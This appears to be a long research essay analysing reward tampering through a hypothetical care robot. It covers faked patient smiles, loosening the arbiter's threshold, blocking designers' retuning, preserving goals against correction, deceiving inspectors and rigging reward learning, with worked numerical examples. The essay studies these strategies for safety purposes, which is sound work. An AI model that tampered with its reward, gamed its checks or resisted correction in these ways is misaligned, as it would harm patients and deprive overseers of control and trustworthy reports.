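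If the robot had thought about both from the start, each desire would have ended up at 0.35. A robot built on a language model might be closer to this case, because language models' training text includes discussions of reward.

A few unearned rewards can undo the protection. Suppose a software fault sometimes makes the arbiter output 1 while the robot is idle and thinking only about the output. With enough repetition, the desire for a high output settles at 1. On ordinary shifts, the robot thinks about both the output and caring for the patient, and still receives 0.7. Its desire to care must therefore settle at −0.3 for the predicted reward to be correct. The updater has trained the robot to expect 0.3 less reward when it cares for the patient than when a faulty arbiter rewards it for doing nothing.

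Byrnes also suspects that the updater may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas, although he says he is still confused about how this works. The care robot might then come to want smiles more than a healthy patient or a high output. It would fake smiles even if the arbiter didn't reward them, at least until the lack of reward retrained it.

Even a weak wish for reward can lead an agent to tamper when tampering takes little effort. A robot that would never trade its patient's health for a higher score might still loosen its arbiter's threshold one evening, because the patient will be no worse off that night. Byrnes is undecided about whether a robot rewarded by a button on a remote control would want to grab the remote, but he still considers the remote a bad idea.

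### The case that smart planners want reward anyway

In Hear This Idea, Cohen replies to Turner with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must work out during each game what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as information about its goal. It may also be able to interfere with what it observes. If an agent gets far more reward than any person could, Cohen doubts that it does so without trying to.

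Cohen thinks part of the disagreement is about words. A critic might say that a chess program wants to win, not to get reward. Cohen would say the program is convinced that reward comes from winning. He sees these as two descriptions of the same program, but thinks his makes it clearer how strong that conviction has to be. The doctor with the thermometer is still a problem for the video-game reply, because an agent can use the score to find out what its goal is without making the score its goal.

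The interviewers also brought up evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making most of them care about it directly. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and still acting on us, and that he expects future training algorithms to discard behaviour that earns less reward much faster. But selection can only act on what happens in training, so if tampering never earns the care robot extra reward there, the algorithm has no direct way to favour robots that tamper.

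Seth Herd, who has done neuroscience research on dopamine, argues in *When is reward ever the optimization target* that smart planning agents do optimize for reward, and that people do too, but badly. His hardest case is the experience machine, an imaginary device from the philosopher Robert Nozick that replaces a person's life with a simulated one full of rewarding experiences. People usually say they would refuse it. Herd thinks this is because the thought of their family suffering without them is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs the pleasures they would get inside. He expects a more rational person, or a capable machine, to add up the expected reward more accurately.

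If he is right, a care robot becomes a greater threat to its arbiter as it gets better at predicting its own reward. But he acknowledges that he is arguing from theory. His explanation also assumes that the thought of their family matters to people because it predicts reward. It could instead matter because they love their family, and they would refuse the machine in that case too.

Another contributor counts AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as an agent that optimizes for reward, because it looks ahead and picks moves by their estimated chance of winning. AlphaZero satisfies the premise about planning, and arguably the one about ranking plans by reward. But it models only a board game, so its plans can't involve an arbiter.

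### Protecting present desires

Suppose the care robot wants its patients to be well and doesn't care about the arbiter's output for its own sake. The output still matters to the robot, because the updater uses it to change what the robot wants. If the arbiter withholds reward whenever an unsmiling patient recovers, the updater will gradually weaken the robot's desire for such patients to recover. A robot that foresees this has a reason to prevent it, because it wants its future patients to be well and won't look after them if it stops caring about them.

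In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes expects an agent to sabotage its updater by default as soon as it can, since an agent is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps that goal. He doesn't think agents would defend every desire equally. For example, he wouldn't mind if his preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry changed one day, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

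A robot with this motive would want the arbiter to return exactly what the robot predicted, because the updater would then have nothing to correct. If the robot predicted 0.7, it would want 0.7 and not 1, because a 1 would strengthen whatever it happened to be thinking about. A technician who looked only for suspiciously high scores would therefore miss this kind of comparator editing, and predictions that suddenly became perfect would be a better clue.

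People sometimes protect their desires from their own reward systems. Byrnes notes in *Reward Function Design* that many people never try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would produce high reward, but people choose plans using their value function, which assigns this plan a low value. Some people go further and take medication. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes people ill when they drink, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effects. Byrnes describes this as essentially editing one's own reward function to agree with one's value function.

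The two medicines work at different points. Naltrexone resembles reweighting, because the opioid still reaches the brain but counts for less. Disulfiram makes drinking produce different sensations, which the brain judges as usual. Both help only if the person takes them before giving in to temptation. Likewise, a programmer must intervene before an agent tampers. Byrnes points out that if an agent plans to edit its reward function, the usual correction after the fact comes too late.

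Most people would call taking naltrexone admirable, but Byrnes replies that this is how it looks to the agent. For a programmer who wrote a reward function to shape an agent's desires, an agent that edits the function to match the desires it already has is hard to predict or control. A care robot that had wrongly learned to value sleeping patients over healthy ones would have the same reason to protect that desire.

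The wish to protect one's desires can also keep an agent away from easy reward. An answer in the online discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* uses this wish to explain why people are wary of wireheading, which means taking direct control of one's own reward signal. The brain slowly prunes circuits it doesn't use, so circuits last longer if they lead a person to keep using them. If a person discovered a source of far greater reward, the circuits behind their present values could fall out of use and be pruned. According to the answer, those circuits therefore steer people away from such sources.

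One commenter objected that avoiding wireheading might just be good long-term hedonism, since people who wirehead make themselves vulnerable and may end up with less pleasure. The reply was that even if an AI did the wireheading for us and guaranteed a very large amount of future pleasure, the outcome still wouldn't seem good. The commenter then said that the brain also rewards curiosity and learning, which wireheading would work against.

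Herd's view and that answer lead to opposite predictions about reflection. If people refuse the experience machine because they miscalculate their expected reward, better reasoning should make them more willing to enter. If they refuse because their values motivate them to protect those values, better reasoning should help them see the danger and refuse more firmly. Similarly, better reasoning would make the care robot more likely to edit its comparator for a higher score in the first case and less likely in the second. In the second case, it might still edit the comparator to stop the updater.

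### Why reflection may favour the concept signal

The next argument is an inference from how the arbiter works and seems to be unpublished. A robot has to use its learned concepts to think about its arbiter. To decide whether 0.5 is the right weight for the cue signal, it has to judge how well smiles indicate that a patient is well. It makes that judgment with its own concept of being well, which also produces the concept signal. The smile detector can't contribute to this reasoning because it outputs only a number, without reasons for it.

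The robot can easily think of cases where the detector is wrong, such as the joke, the sedative and the patient with facial paralysis. Its own mistakes are harder to see, because it would no longer hold a belief it knew was false.

Suppose the two signals have disagreed sharply 100 times, and the detector was right 40 of those times. A robot that reviews these cases by its own judgement will find the detector wrong in all 100, unless it has learned something new in the meantime. It would then recommend the settings that suited the patient with facial paralysis, a weight of 0 and a threshold of 1, for every patient. With those settings, it could get full reward for any patient by persuading itself that the patient is fine.

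The bias makes the wish to protect present desires more dangerous, because the robot could tamper in good faith, believing it was repairing a faulty instrument. It could even do this without breaking any rules, by sending a technician an honest report that lists the detector's errors but omits the robot's own, which it doesn't know about.

One objection is that people often defer to pain against their own reasoning. A runner may be convinced that her knee is fine and still stop because it hurts, since pain makes running unpleasant whatever she believes. The arbiter works in a similar way when it withholds reward from a robot that has an excellent explanation for the gap between its cues and its concepts. But pain is effective partly because people can't switch it off at will. When a painkiller is within reach, many runners take it and finish the race. The example supports keeping the arbiter's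 settings where the robot can't reach them, but it is less reassuring about a robot that can.

The cue signal may also influence the robot long before it starts to reflect. The signal helps determine the rewards from which the robot learns its desires, and early desires can shape later reasoning. *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* describes a person who learned early on not to steal and is now considering utilitarianism, which might approve of robbing a bank if the money made enough people happy. The rule against stealing can lead the person to reject utilitarianism, to use it only for other questions, or to choose a version that also forbids theft. A care robot whose early rewards depended on smiles might likewise reject any reasoning that implies smiles don't matter.

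That would weaken the bias towards concepts, but it wouldn't restore an independent check, because the robot can rationalize a desire for smiles that has become part of its own thinking, just as it can any other desire. As Byrnes points out in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an updater that works by rules of thumb is also bound to produce somewhat incoherent desires, so the same plan may seem attractive or unattractive depending on how the agent thinks about it. The robot might therefore approve of a looser threshold for its arbiter when it thinks of the change as "trusting my judgement", but not when it thinks of it as "ignoring the patient's face".

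The robot could also learn to distrust its own arguments. If a nurse checked 20 of the 100 disagreements and found that the detector was right in 8, the robot would have evidence that its judgement fails in about 40% of such cases, however certain it feels. It should then want to keep the cue signal as a check on its judgement. This requires outside verdicts, which are scarce, and the robot must not treat the current case as an exception.

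A designer could build in some of the distrust. In Hear This Idea, Cohen describes a pessimistic agent he designed, which keeps several models of the world that fit its past observations reasonably well. It judges each plan by whichever model predicts the worst result. If every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act in its place, and by watching what happens it eventually learns to earn at least as much reward as the mentor. Cohen expects it to avoid radically new actions, because at least one of its models will predict that they go badly. Loosening the threshold would be a new action for a care robot of this kind. One of its models might predict that technicians would notice and switch it off, which would be enough to deter it. But the robot would be avoiding a loss of reward, so it might not hold back if technicians routinely let such changes pass.

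### Coming to endorse correction

Although Byrnes expects sabotage by default, he thinks an agent could come to like its updater and want it to keep working. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* he treats this as one aspect of corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. If the reward function were just right, the updater's edits might make the agent value the updater's continued work. Alternatively, programmers who could read the agent's concepts might find the concept of the updater continuing undisturbed and manually give that concept a very high value. Byrnes suspects that programmers would also need tools for reading concepts to get the reward function right.

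A care robot that learns to endorse its arbiter does so from rewards the arbiter outputs, so it has to learn this before it can tamper. If it discovers its threshold first, it may cut off the rewards that would have taught it to leave the threshold alone.

What the robot endorses also has to be specific enough. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes sketches an agent that makes paperclips and judges each plan by whether there will be lots of paperclips and whether humans will remain in control. The word "remain" is important because an agent that only wanted humans to end up in control could take power now and return it much later. Similarly, a care robot that only wanted its arbiter to have the right settings in the end could disable it while a patient was in its care and restore it afterwards.

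The endorsement would have to cover corrections the robot disagrees with. Suppose it is sure that an unsmiling patient is well, and a technician who has read the nurse's notes raises the weight of the cue signal from 0.5 to 0.8. The robot predicts that the new setting will make it care less about patients like this one, and thinks the technician is mistaken. If it accepts only corrections it agrees with, it will block this change. A robot that endorses being corrected would tell the technician why it objects and leave the new setting in place.

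## Scoring the future with today's arbiter

The argument that a robot would tamper to get more reward assumed that it rates plans by what the arbiter will output in the future. A designer can instead use current-arbiter evaluation, in which the robot predicts what each plan would lead to and scores every prediction with the arbiter as it is now, even for times when it expects the arbiter to have changed. Loosening the threshold later would then not raise a plan's score, because the future threshold isn't used to calculate it.

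The idea comes from research on programs that can rewrite themselves. The researchers who have analysed it most closely use diagrams to work out what an agent has a reason to influence.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram maps a decision. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

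Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved in *Agent Incentives* (2021) that, in a diagram with one decision, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that thing and then to a diamond.

One of their examples is a program that chooses which posts to show a user to get as many clicks as possible. The posts can change the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the program may get more clicks by changing them. For instance, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the program can't influence those, because they formed before it showed any posts.

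The designers could instead reward the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions. The posts might still change the user's opinions as a side effect, but the changed opinions would not affect the reward, so the program would have nothing to gain from changing them.

An instrumental goal is impossible without a path in the diagram, but a path only shows that the goal is possible. Whether the agent has it depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. The test also depends on drawing the right arrows. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the rule that a path should lead from one thing to another exactly when an outside change to the first could affect the second. The person drawing the diagram still chooses how much detail to include. A single circle for "the state of the world", covering both the patient and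 the arbiter, would be accurate but would hide any path that runs through the arbiter alone.

These diagrams also assume the agent maximizes whatever is in the diamonds, so they can't show whether training would produce such an agent.

### Where the arbiter fits

Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to analyse reward tampering, and each part of an arbiter fits naturally into their model. The weight, threshold and code are parameters of the reward function and can change from one step to the next. Let θₙ stand for all three at step n. The cue signal, c, is computed from an observation. The concept signal, k, is read from the robot's belief state, which summarizes what the robot has seen and done so far.

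An ordinary reward-maximizing robot at step n tries to maximize the total

V(cₙ₊₁, kₙ₊₁; θₙ₊₁) + V(cₙ₊₂, kₙ₊₂; θₙ₊₂) + …

The robot's action can affect its total score through the patient's condition, as the designers intend, or through the arbiter's later settings, bypassing the patient. The second path may give the robot an instrumental goal to tamper with the arbiter. One exception is a reward function that already gives the highest score in every situation. A robot whose arbiter always returned 1 would gain nothing by tampering, but it would also have no reason to look after anyone.

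Current-arbiter evaluation replaces every later θ with θₙ:

V(cₙ₊₁, kₙ₊₁; θₙ) + V(cₙ₊₂, kₙ₊₂; θₙ) + …

The later settings no longer have an arrow leading to the reward. The robot can't influence θₙ, because those settings are already in place when it chooses its action.

To score the future with today's arbiter, the robot must be able to run that arbiter on imagined situations, using a predicted smile and a predicted belief. Byrnes's brain-like agent can't do this, so the approach requires a different kind of planner.

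### From Gödel machines to a chess program

Everitt and colleagues suggest that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to come across the problem, while designing a program that can change any of its own code. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the program makes a rewrite only after finding a proof that it would give higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that some true statements can't be proved, and it has to pass up any improvement whose value it can't prove.

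The same rule applies to the machine's goal. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) quotes a later paper by Schmidhuber, who writes that the machine must first prove that a new utility function is "useful according to the present utility function".

This protects the arbiter only if the present utility function refers to the right thing. In Schmidhuber's typical example, that function is the sum of the rewards the machine receives as inputs. A care robot with that goal might be able to prove that loosening its threshold is useful, because it would then receive higher rewards. To prevent this, its goal has to be to score well by θₙ, whatever rewards a later arbiter sends it.

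Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate the difference with a chess program that types its moves as text, such as "Knight F3". Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A program that scores each future with the utility function it will have at the time gets the highest possible score by typing the command. After that, its only remaining goal may be to stop anyone from changing the function back. A program that scores the future with its present function has a reason not to type the command, because it would then no longer try to win.

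The paper proves that a planner of the second kind makes only harmless changes to itself, as long as it also predicts how each change would affect its later behaviour. Hibbard had proved a weaker result, for agents that change themselves only when the change is a strict improvement. The newer proof covers agents however they break ties. It also assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, so the result doesn't depend on blocking self-modification.

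But neither proof stops the chess program from hacking the software that reports who won. Similarly, scoring the future with the current arbiter removes a motive for changing the arbiter, but it doesn't by itself stop the robot from falsifying the arbiter's inputs.

### Ten steps with the care robot

Suppose the care robot has ten steps left with its patient. It can provide honest care, which earns 0.7 per step, or it can spend the first step tampering, which earns nothing, and then use a drug to fake a smile for the other nine. While the smile is faked, the cue signal is 1 and the concept signal is 0.2. Today's settings are w = 0.5 and t = 0.3.

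| Plan | Total by the arbiter in force at each step | Total by today's arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Honest care for ten steps | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Raise t to 0.8, then fake nine smiles | 5.4 | 0 |
| Raise t to 0.8 and w to 1, then fake nine smiles | 9.0 | 0 |

An ordinary reward maximizer would change both settings, because 9.0 is more than 7.0. Today's arbiter rejects all nine fakes, because the gap of 0.8 exceeds its threshold of 0.3. A robot that scores the plans with today's arbiter therefore chooses honest care, even if it knows exactly how to tamper and what the later arbiter would output.

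The designers could instead have the utility function penalize any change to the arbiter. The 2016 paper points out that this is unnecessary and could prevent useful changes, such as making the code run faster.

Current-arbiter evaluation doesn't correct mistakes in today's arbiter. The robot can still use the slack in the threshold to earn 0.85 per step with a small fake, or 8.5 over ten steps. This is more than it would earn from honest care, and it requires no change to the arbiter.

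### When the designers want a change

Suppose the designers plan to retune the arbiter after the first step. The patient needs painful exercises that will improve their health but make them smile less, so the designers want to give the cue signal less weight. The behaviour that follows the retuning would average 0.4 per step under today's arbiter, which would reject some of the readings taken during the exercises. The robot can prevent the retuning by spending the first step disconnecting itself from the update server.

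The agent's choice depends on what it assumes about its own later actions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner by how they treat time-inconsistency (TI), which here means that an agent's preferred plan changes as its reward function changes. A TI-considering agent takes into account that its later self may have different goals and act on them, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present goals will guide all of its later actions.

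Both kinds score the future with today's arbiter, but they predict different futures:

| Choice | TI-considering robot expects | TI-ignoring robot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the retuning | 0.7 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.3 | 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 |
| Spend a step blocking it | 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 | 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 |

The TI-considering robot blocks the retuning. It would do so even if blocking took three steps, since seven steps of honest care earn 4.9. It would also use one step to block a much milder change if today's arbiter would score the resulting behaviour below about 0.62 on average. A benefit to the patient counts only to the extent that it raises the score from today's arbiter.

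This is a numerical version of AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's general argument, made in 2008, that an agent will protect its present desires. According to the 2016 paper, such an agent may also want to stop learning if learning would change its utility function. A TI-considering care robot could therefore want to freeze an arbiter that was supposed to adjust its own settings.

The TI-ignoring robot leaves the designers alone because it expects that blocking them would lower its score by 0.7. It predicts a score of 7.0 by today's arbiter but will actually get 4.3. It may know all about the retuning, including the date, but it doesn't use this knowledge when it rates plans. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea to make agents safe to interrupt.

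But the TI-ignoring robot also has no reason to protect the arbiter. If a faulty update were about to set the threshold to 1, the robot would make the same calculation and do nothing. It might also damage the arbiter. Suppose clearing its memory would take no extra time but would wipe the threshold. A TI-considering robot would predict nine steps of faked smiles and avoid the damage. A TI-ignoring robot would expect 7.0 either way, because it assumes that it will go on caring for the patient as it would now.

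The agent may also start things it won't finish. For example, it might start a patient on tablets that are dangerous to stop suddenly, even though it knows that tomorrow's retuning will make it stop giving them.

According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice between the two depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or for users to be able to change it. For the care robot, letting users change it seems more important, because technicians can keep a backup of the settings but can't use it if the robot won't let them install it.

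The learning algorithm may affect which kind of planner a designer gets. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally be TI-considering. Q-learning learns from the action it estimates to be best, so it may naturally be TI-ignoring.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare these agents in the grid where designers want diamonds but the initial reward function favours rocks. The reward at each step is

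(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either 1 or −1. Stepping on a setting's tile flips it. When the agent passes the user, the diamonds setting becomes 1 and the rocks setting becomes −1.

A standard agent makes both settings 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. A TI-considering agent that uses its current reward function avoids both the tiles and the user, and collects rocks. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't change the settings itself. It passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

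The last result depends partly on the layout, because the user is right next to the agent's starting square. The agent doesn't go to the user to find out what to collect. If the user were in a distant corner, a TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to make the trip and could go on collecting rocks. An agent would have a reason to look for the user only if it treated the right settings as something to learn.

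A designer can also remove a path without changing how the agent scores later steps. *MONA* (2025) describes an agent that optimizes only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of its current action. The overseer bases that approval on the longer-term consequences they expect. Such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so a care robot built this way would have no reason to spend one step tampering to get nine fakes. It could still have a reason to mislead the overseer about what its current action will lead to, or to tamper in a way that benefits it immediately.

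### Three assumptions

The results for current-arbiter evaluation depend on assumptions about the reward function, each of which corresponds to missing arrows in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues list three:

- Private: the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- State-based: the reward for a given step depends on the state of the world at that step, and not on what the reward function has become by then.
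- Uninformative: the reward function's settings don't help predict what will happen in the world.

Under all three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. Under the first two alone, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

An arbiter could easily fail to be private. Suppose that, as a precaution, the designers make it call a nurse whenever it withholds reward. The threshold then affects the patient through the nurse. The robot could spend a step lowering the threshold to 0, so that the slightest disagreement calls her. If her help raised both signals from 0.7 to 0.8, the remaining nine steps would earn 7.2 by today's arbiter, compared with 7.0 for ten steps with the threshold left alone. Even a TI-ignoring robot would tamper, because the nurse's help raises its score. The patient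 benefits in this case, but if the nurse tended to get in the way, the same reasoning would favour raising the threshold to keep her out.

Everitt and colleagues mention another failure of privacy, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. A care robot might similarly tighten its threshold before an inspection so that inspectors who see the strict setting will let it work with less supervision.

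The robot may also learn about a patient from the arbiter's settings, for example if technicians set the weight to 0 for patients with facial paralysis. A TI-considering robot might then change the weight just to see how the technicians react. If they quickly change it back, they probably know something about the patient that the robot doesn't. A TI-ignoring robot avoids this problem if it also assumes that its later self won't see the later settings.

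The state-based assumption is the hardest to satisfy for an arbiter that reads the robot's beliefs. Two robots could watch the same patient and report different concept signals, so the score depends on more than the patient's condition. The beliefs might also be about the arbiter. If the robot's concept of a well patient includes being looked after by a robot with a sound arbiter, its concept signal would fall when it expected someone to damage the arbiter. That would give it a reason to guard the arbiter, but also to block technicians whose changes it considered unsound.

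When an arbiter adjusts its own settings, "today's arbiter" could mean its current settings alone or those settings plus the rule that adjusts them. In the earlier example, a robot gradually increased a faked smile over seven periods, and the threshold rose with it. The robot's total was 3.29, compared with 2.45 if it had kept the smile at the original limit. Scoring the plan with today's threshold of 0.3 reduces its total to 0.35, because that threshold accepts only the first reading. If the adjustment rule is included, the plan still earns 3.29. The robot therefore has to evaluate plans with today's settings held fixed.

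### Today's beliefs

Holding the arbiter's settings fixed isn't enough if the robot can corrupt its own judgement. Suppose it spends one step altering itself to believe that every smiling patient is well, then drugs its patient for nine steps. The cue and concept signals will both be 1 during those nine steps, so today's arbiter gives the plan 9.0. To prevent this, the robot must also predict the concept signal using its present understanding of patients. It knows now that a drugged patient would be doing badly, so it predicts a concept signal of k = 0.2 for those nine steps. The gap between cue and concept is then 0.8, and the plan scores 0.

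Hibbard proposes basing reward on an agent's beliefs. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He wants them to be well and judges this from his mental model, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about them. Watching a film can change what he sees without changing what he believes about the dogs.

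Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a device called a delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations with any it likes. They argued that reward-maximizing agents would use the box. In response, Hibbard built two small examples in which an agent with a belief-based goal would not use it.

In the simpler example, the agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts a true-or-false variable. The variable keeps its value for four steps and is then reset at random. An agent that watches it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If the agent uses the box, it loses track of the variable, and its average falls to 0.5.

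Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the general case. He also notes that in a world with no randomness, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. His agents earn points by being right, whereas the care robot's concept signal rises when the robot believes the patient is well, whether or not this is true. The care robot is protected from the plan to corrupt its judgement because it scores the plan with its present beliefs about how patients work.

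The protection creates a new version of the earlier problem. Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, the part that turns observations into beliefs and predictions. Such a robot could still learn that its patient has a fever, but it might refuse a training course that would change how it judges fevers, because its later self would then pursue a different idea of health. If it expected a reward of 0.4 per step after the course, judged by today's standards, it would expect a total of 4.3 from taking the course and 6.3 from using a step to avoid it, so it would avoid the course.

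Hibbard considers a similar objection to his own proof that agents will preserve their utility functions, which is that the proof might seem to imply an agent would refuse a more accurate model of the world. He replies that an agent can't judge a better model by looking ahead with its present one. It has to learn the better model from its past observations, which it does automatically in his framework. This reply works only if the agent can't interfere with the learning.

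A TI-ignoring robot has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private. But it has no reason to keep the model readable either. For example, it would do nothing to stop further training from reversing the order in which the model stores "well" and "unwell". A TI-considering robot might try to prevent the training or make sure the arbiter changed to match. The designers of a TI-ignoring robot would have to check for such changes themselves.

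In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) discusses the broader problem of keeping an agent's utility function consistent with its definition. In his earlier paper, a designer writes a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent matches it to something in its learned model. The match can change as the model changes.

The threshold can also give the robot a reason not to learn about its patient, even without tampering. This is an inference from the arbiter's rule. Suppose a patient smiles whatever happens, so c is always 0.9, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the patient is well. With k = 0.7, the arbiter returns 0.8. A check-up would show whether the patient is well. If so, k rises to 1 and the arbiter returns 0.95. If not, k falls to 0, the gap between c and k exceeds the threshold, and the arbiter returns 0. The expected score after a check-up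 is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, which is lower than the 0.8 the robot gets without one.

A plain average of the two signals would give an expected score of 0.8 with or without the check-up. The robot might still do the check-up if the result would help it treat the patient, since better health would raise later scores. It would have no such reason if it couldn't treat the illness.

Belief-based rewards also need beliefs that contain the right information. In Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that adds fake diamonds to its observations, the agent starts with clear vision and can remove the fakes later. Keeping track of where the real diamonds are therefore helps a model predict future observations, and a reward function could use the agent's beliefs about those locations.

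A care robot may be in a worse position. If an illness never produces a sign the robot could observe, training the robot to predict its observations does nothing to make its model represent the illness. The patient would keep smiling, the robot would sincerely believe the patient was well, and the arbiter would detect nothing wrong.

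## Treating the right settings as a fact to be learned

A robot that scores future outcomes with its current arbiter either resists a planned retuning or plans as if it won't happen. Designers might avoid both problems by giving the robot the goal of scoring well under the right weight and threshold, which it doesn't know. It would treat its two signals and its overseers' answers as evidence about what they are, so a technician's correction would give it useful information about its own goal.

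### Reward as evidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward teaches the agent which situations are valuable and is also what the agent is supposed to maximize. In the slides for his talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that these roles are separate in people and animals. On his account, a reward signal, such as the one triggered by high-calorie food, is evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which the mind estimates and tries to maximize. He compares this to vision, where a signal from the retina leads the brain to represent an object as far away, but the representation is about the distance, not the retina.

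On this view, a faked reward is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know what causes it. An agent that treats reward as evidence has no reason to fake it, because it would only be misleading itself about its own goal. A care robot of this kind would gain nothing by drugging its patient into smiling, since it would know that the drug caused the smile.

The discounting requires some reasoning, though. De Font-Reaulx notes that a simple updater that ignores where a reward came from can still learn basic value if the signal is right on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. Tampering makes a signal systematically misleading, so the simple updater is unreliable when the robot tampers. The designers therefore have to build a robot that works out what its signals imply about the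 hidden quantity.

The concept signal may depend partly on the patient's smile, and a robot that judges the smile detector by its own concepts is biased against the detector. At least some of the evidence about the right weight for the arbiter to use therefore has to come from someone else, such as a nurse.

### Steering the answer

Suppose a nurse knows which signal to trust for each patient. If she says "trust the cue", the robot sets w to 1, and if she says "trust the concept", it sets w to 0. The threshold is switched off by keeping t at 1, which makes the arithmetic simple. Before the robot meets a patient, it considers the two answers equally likely, so the expected value of w is 0.5.

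An honest question doesn't change this expectation, because the robot can't predict the answer. But if the robot can ask a leading question that always makes the nurse say "trust the cue", the expected weight becomes 1. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent can shift the expected result like this. At every point in an unriggable process, the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever it does from then on.

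The robot could also replace the nurse's answer with a coin flip. The expected weight would still be 0.5, so the process is unriggable if honest questions and coin flips are the robot's only options. But the weight would no longer depend on which signal deserves trust.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's actions can only help it discover those facts. For the arbiter's settings, θ, this means

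P(θ | history) = the sum, over all possible worlds, of P(θ | world) × P(world | history)

The coin flip breaks this condition. In some possible world, the nurse would say "trust the cue" and the coin would land on "trust the concept". If the robot asks her, it becomes certain that the right weight is 1, so it must be 1 in every world where she would give that answer. If the robot flips the coin, it becomes certain that the right weight is 0, so it must be 0 in every world where the coin would land that way. The right weight in this world would therefore have to be both 1 and 0, which is impossible.

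Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, translates between this framework and the one Everitt and colleagues use for reward tampering. In a comment there, Ryan Carey guesses that the two conditions differ much as average and individual effects do in the study of treatments. On this reading, the agent's actions have no effect on the reward function on average in an unriggable process, and no effect in any individual case in an uninfluenceable one.

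An agent can cheat a lot without changing the average. Suppose half the patients smile out of politeness, with c = 1 and k = 0.4, and the nurse tells the robot to trust the concept. For the other half, the robot's own judgement is too optimistic, with c = 0.4 and k = 1, and she tells it to trust the cue.

| What the robot does | Average weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly | 0.5 | 0.4 |
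| Asks the leading question | 1 | 0.7 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Reverses the nurse's answer | 0.5 | 1 |

Reversing the answer earns the most reward because the robot then always relies on the misleading signal. Armstrong and colleagues give a similar example with a chess program. A coin flip decides which side the program plays, and it normally earns reward if that side wins. Before the flip, the program can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's wins instead. Each side is still equally likely to be the rewarded one, but the program now only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

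The table assumes that the robot chooses its method before it meets the patient. If the robot has already noticed a polite smile, it knows the nurse will say "trust the concept", and it can raise the expected weight from 0 to 0.5 by flipping a coin instead. This extra knowledge makes the same process riggable.

The main example in *Pitfalls* depends on the agent's knowledge in the same way. A child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, it is unriggable but influenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

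A designer who checks an arbiter for rigging also has to average the reward functions, as the definition does, rather than the settings. With the threshold off, the score is linear in the weight w, so averaging the weight gives the same result. Averaging the threshold can give a different result. For example, a threshold that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 averages 0.3, but it accepts a gap of 0.5 half the time, while a fixed threshold of 0.3 never accepts it.

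### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid. The agent gets a reward of 10 for collecting money if banking is the right career, and 1 for collecting a stethoscope if medicine is. It loses 0.1 every turn. Until it asks a parent, its reward function is an even mixture of the banking and medicine reward functions.

In one version, the agent knows that its mother will say "banker". It still walks over to ask her before it collects the money, because its reward function changes only when it hears her answer. It earns a reward of 9.5, but would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. The detour leads to a worse result under both reward functions.

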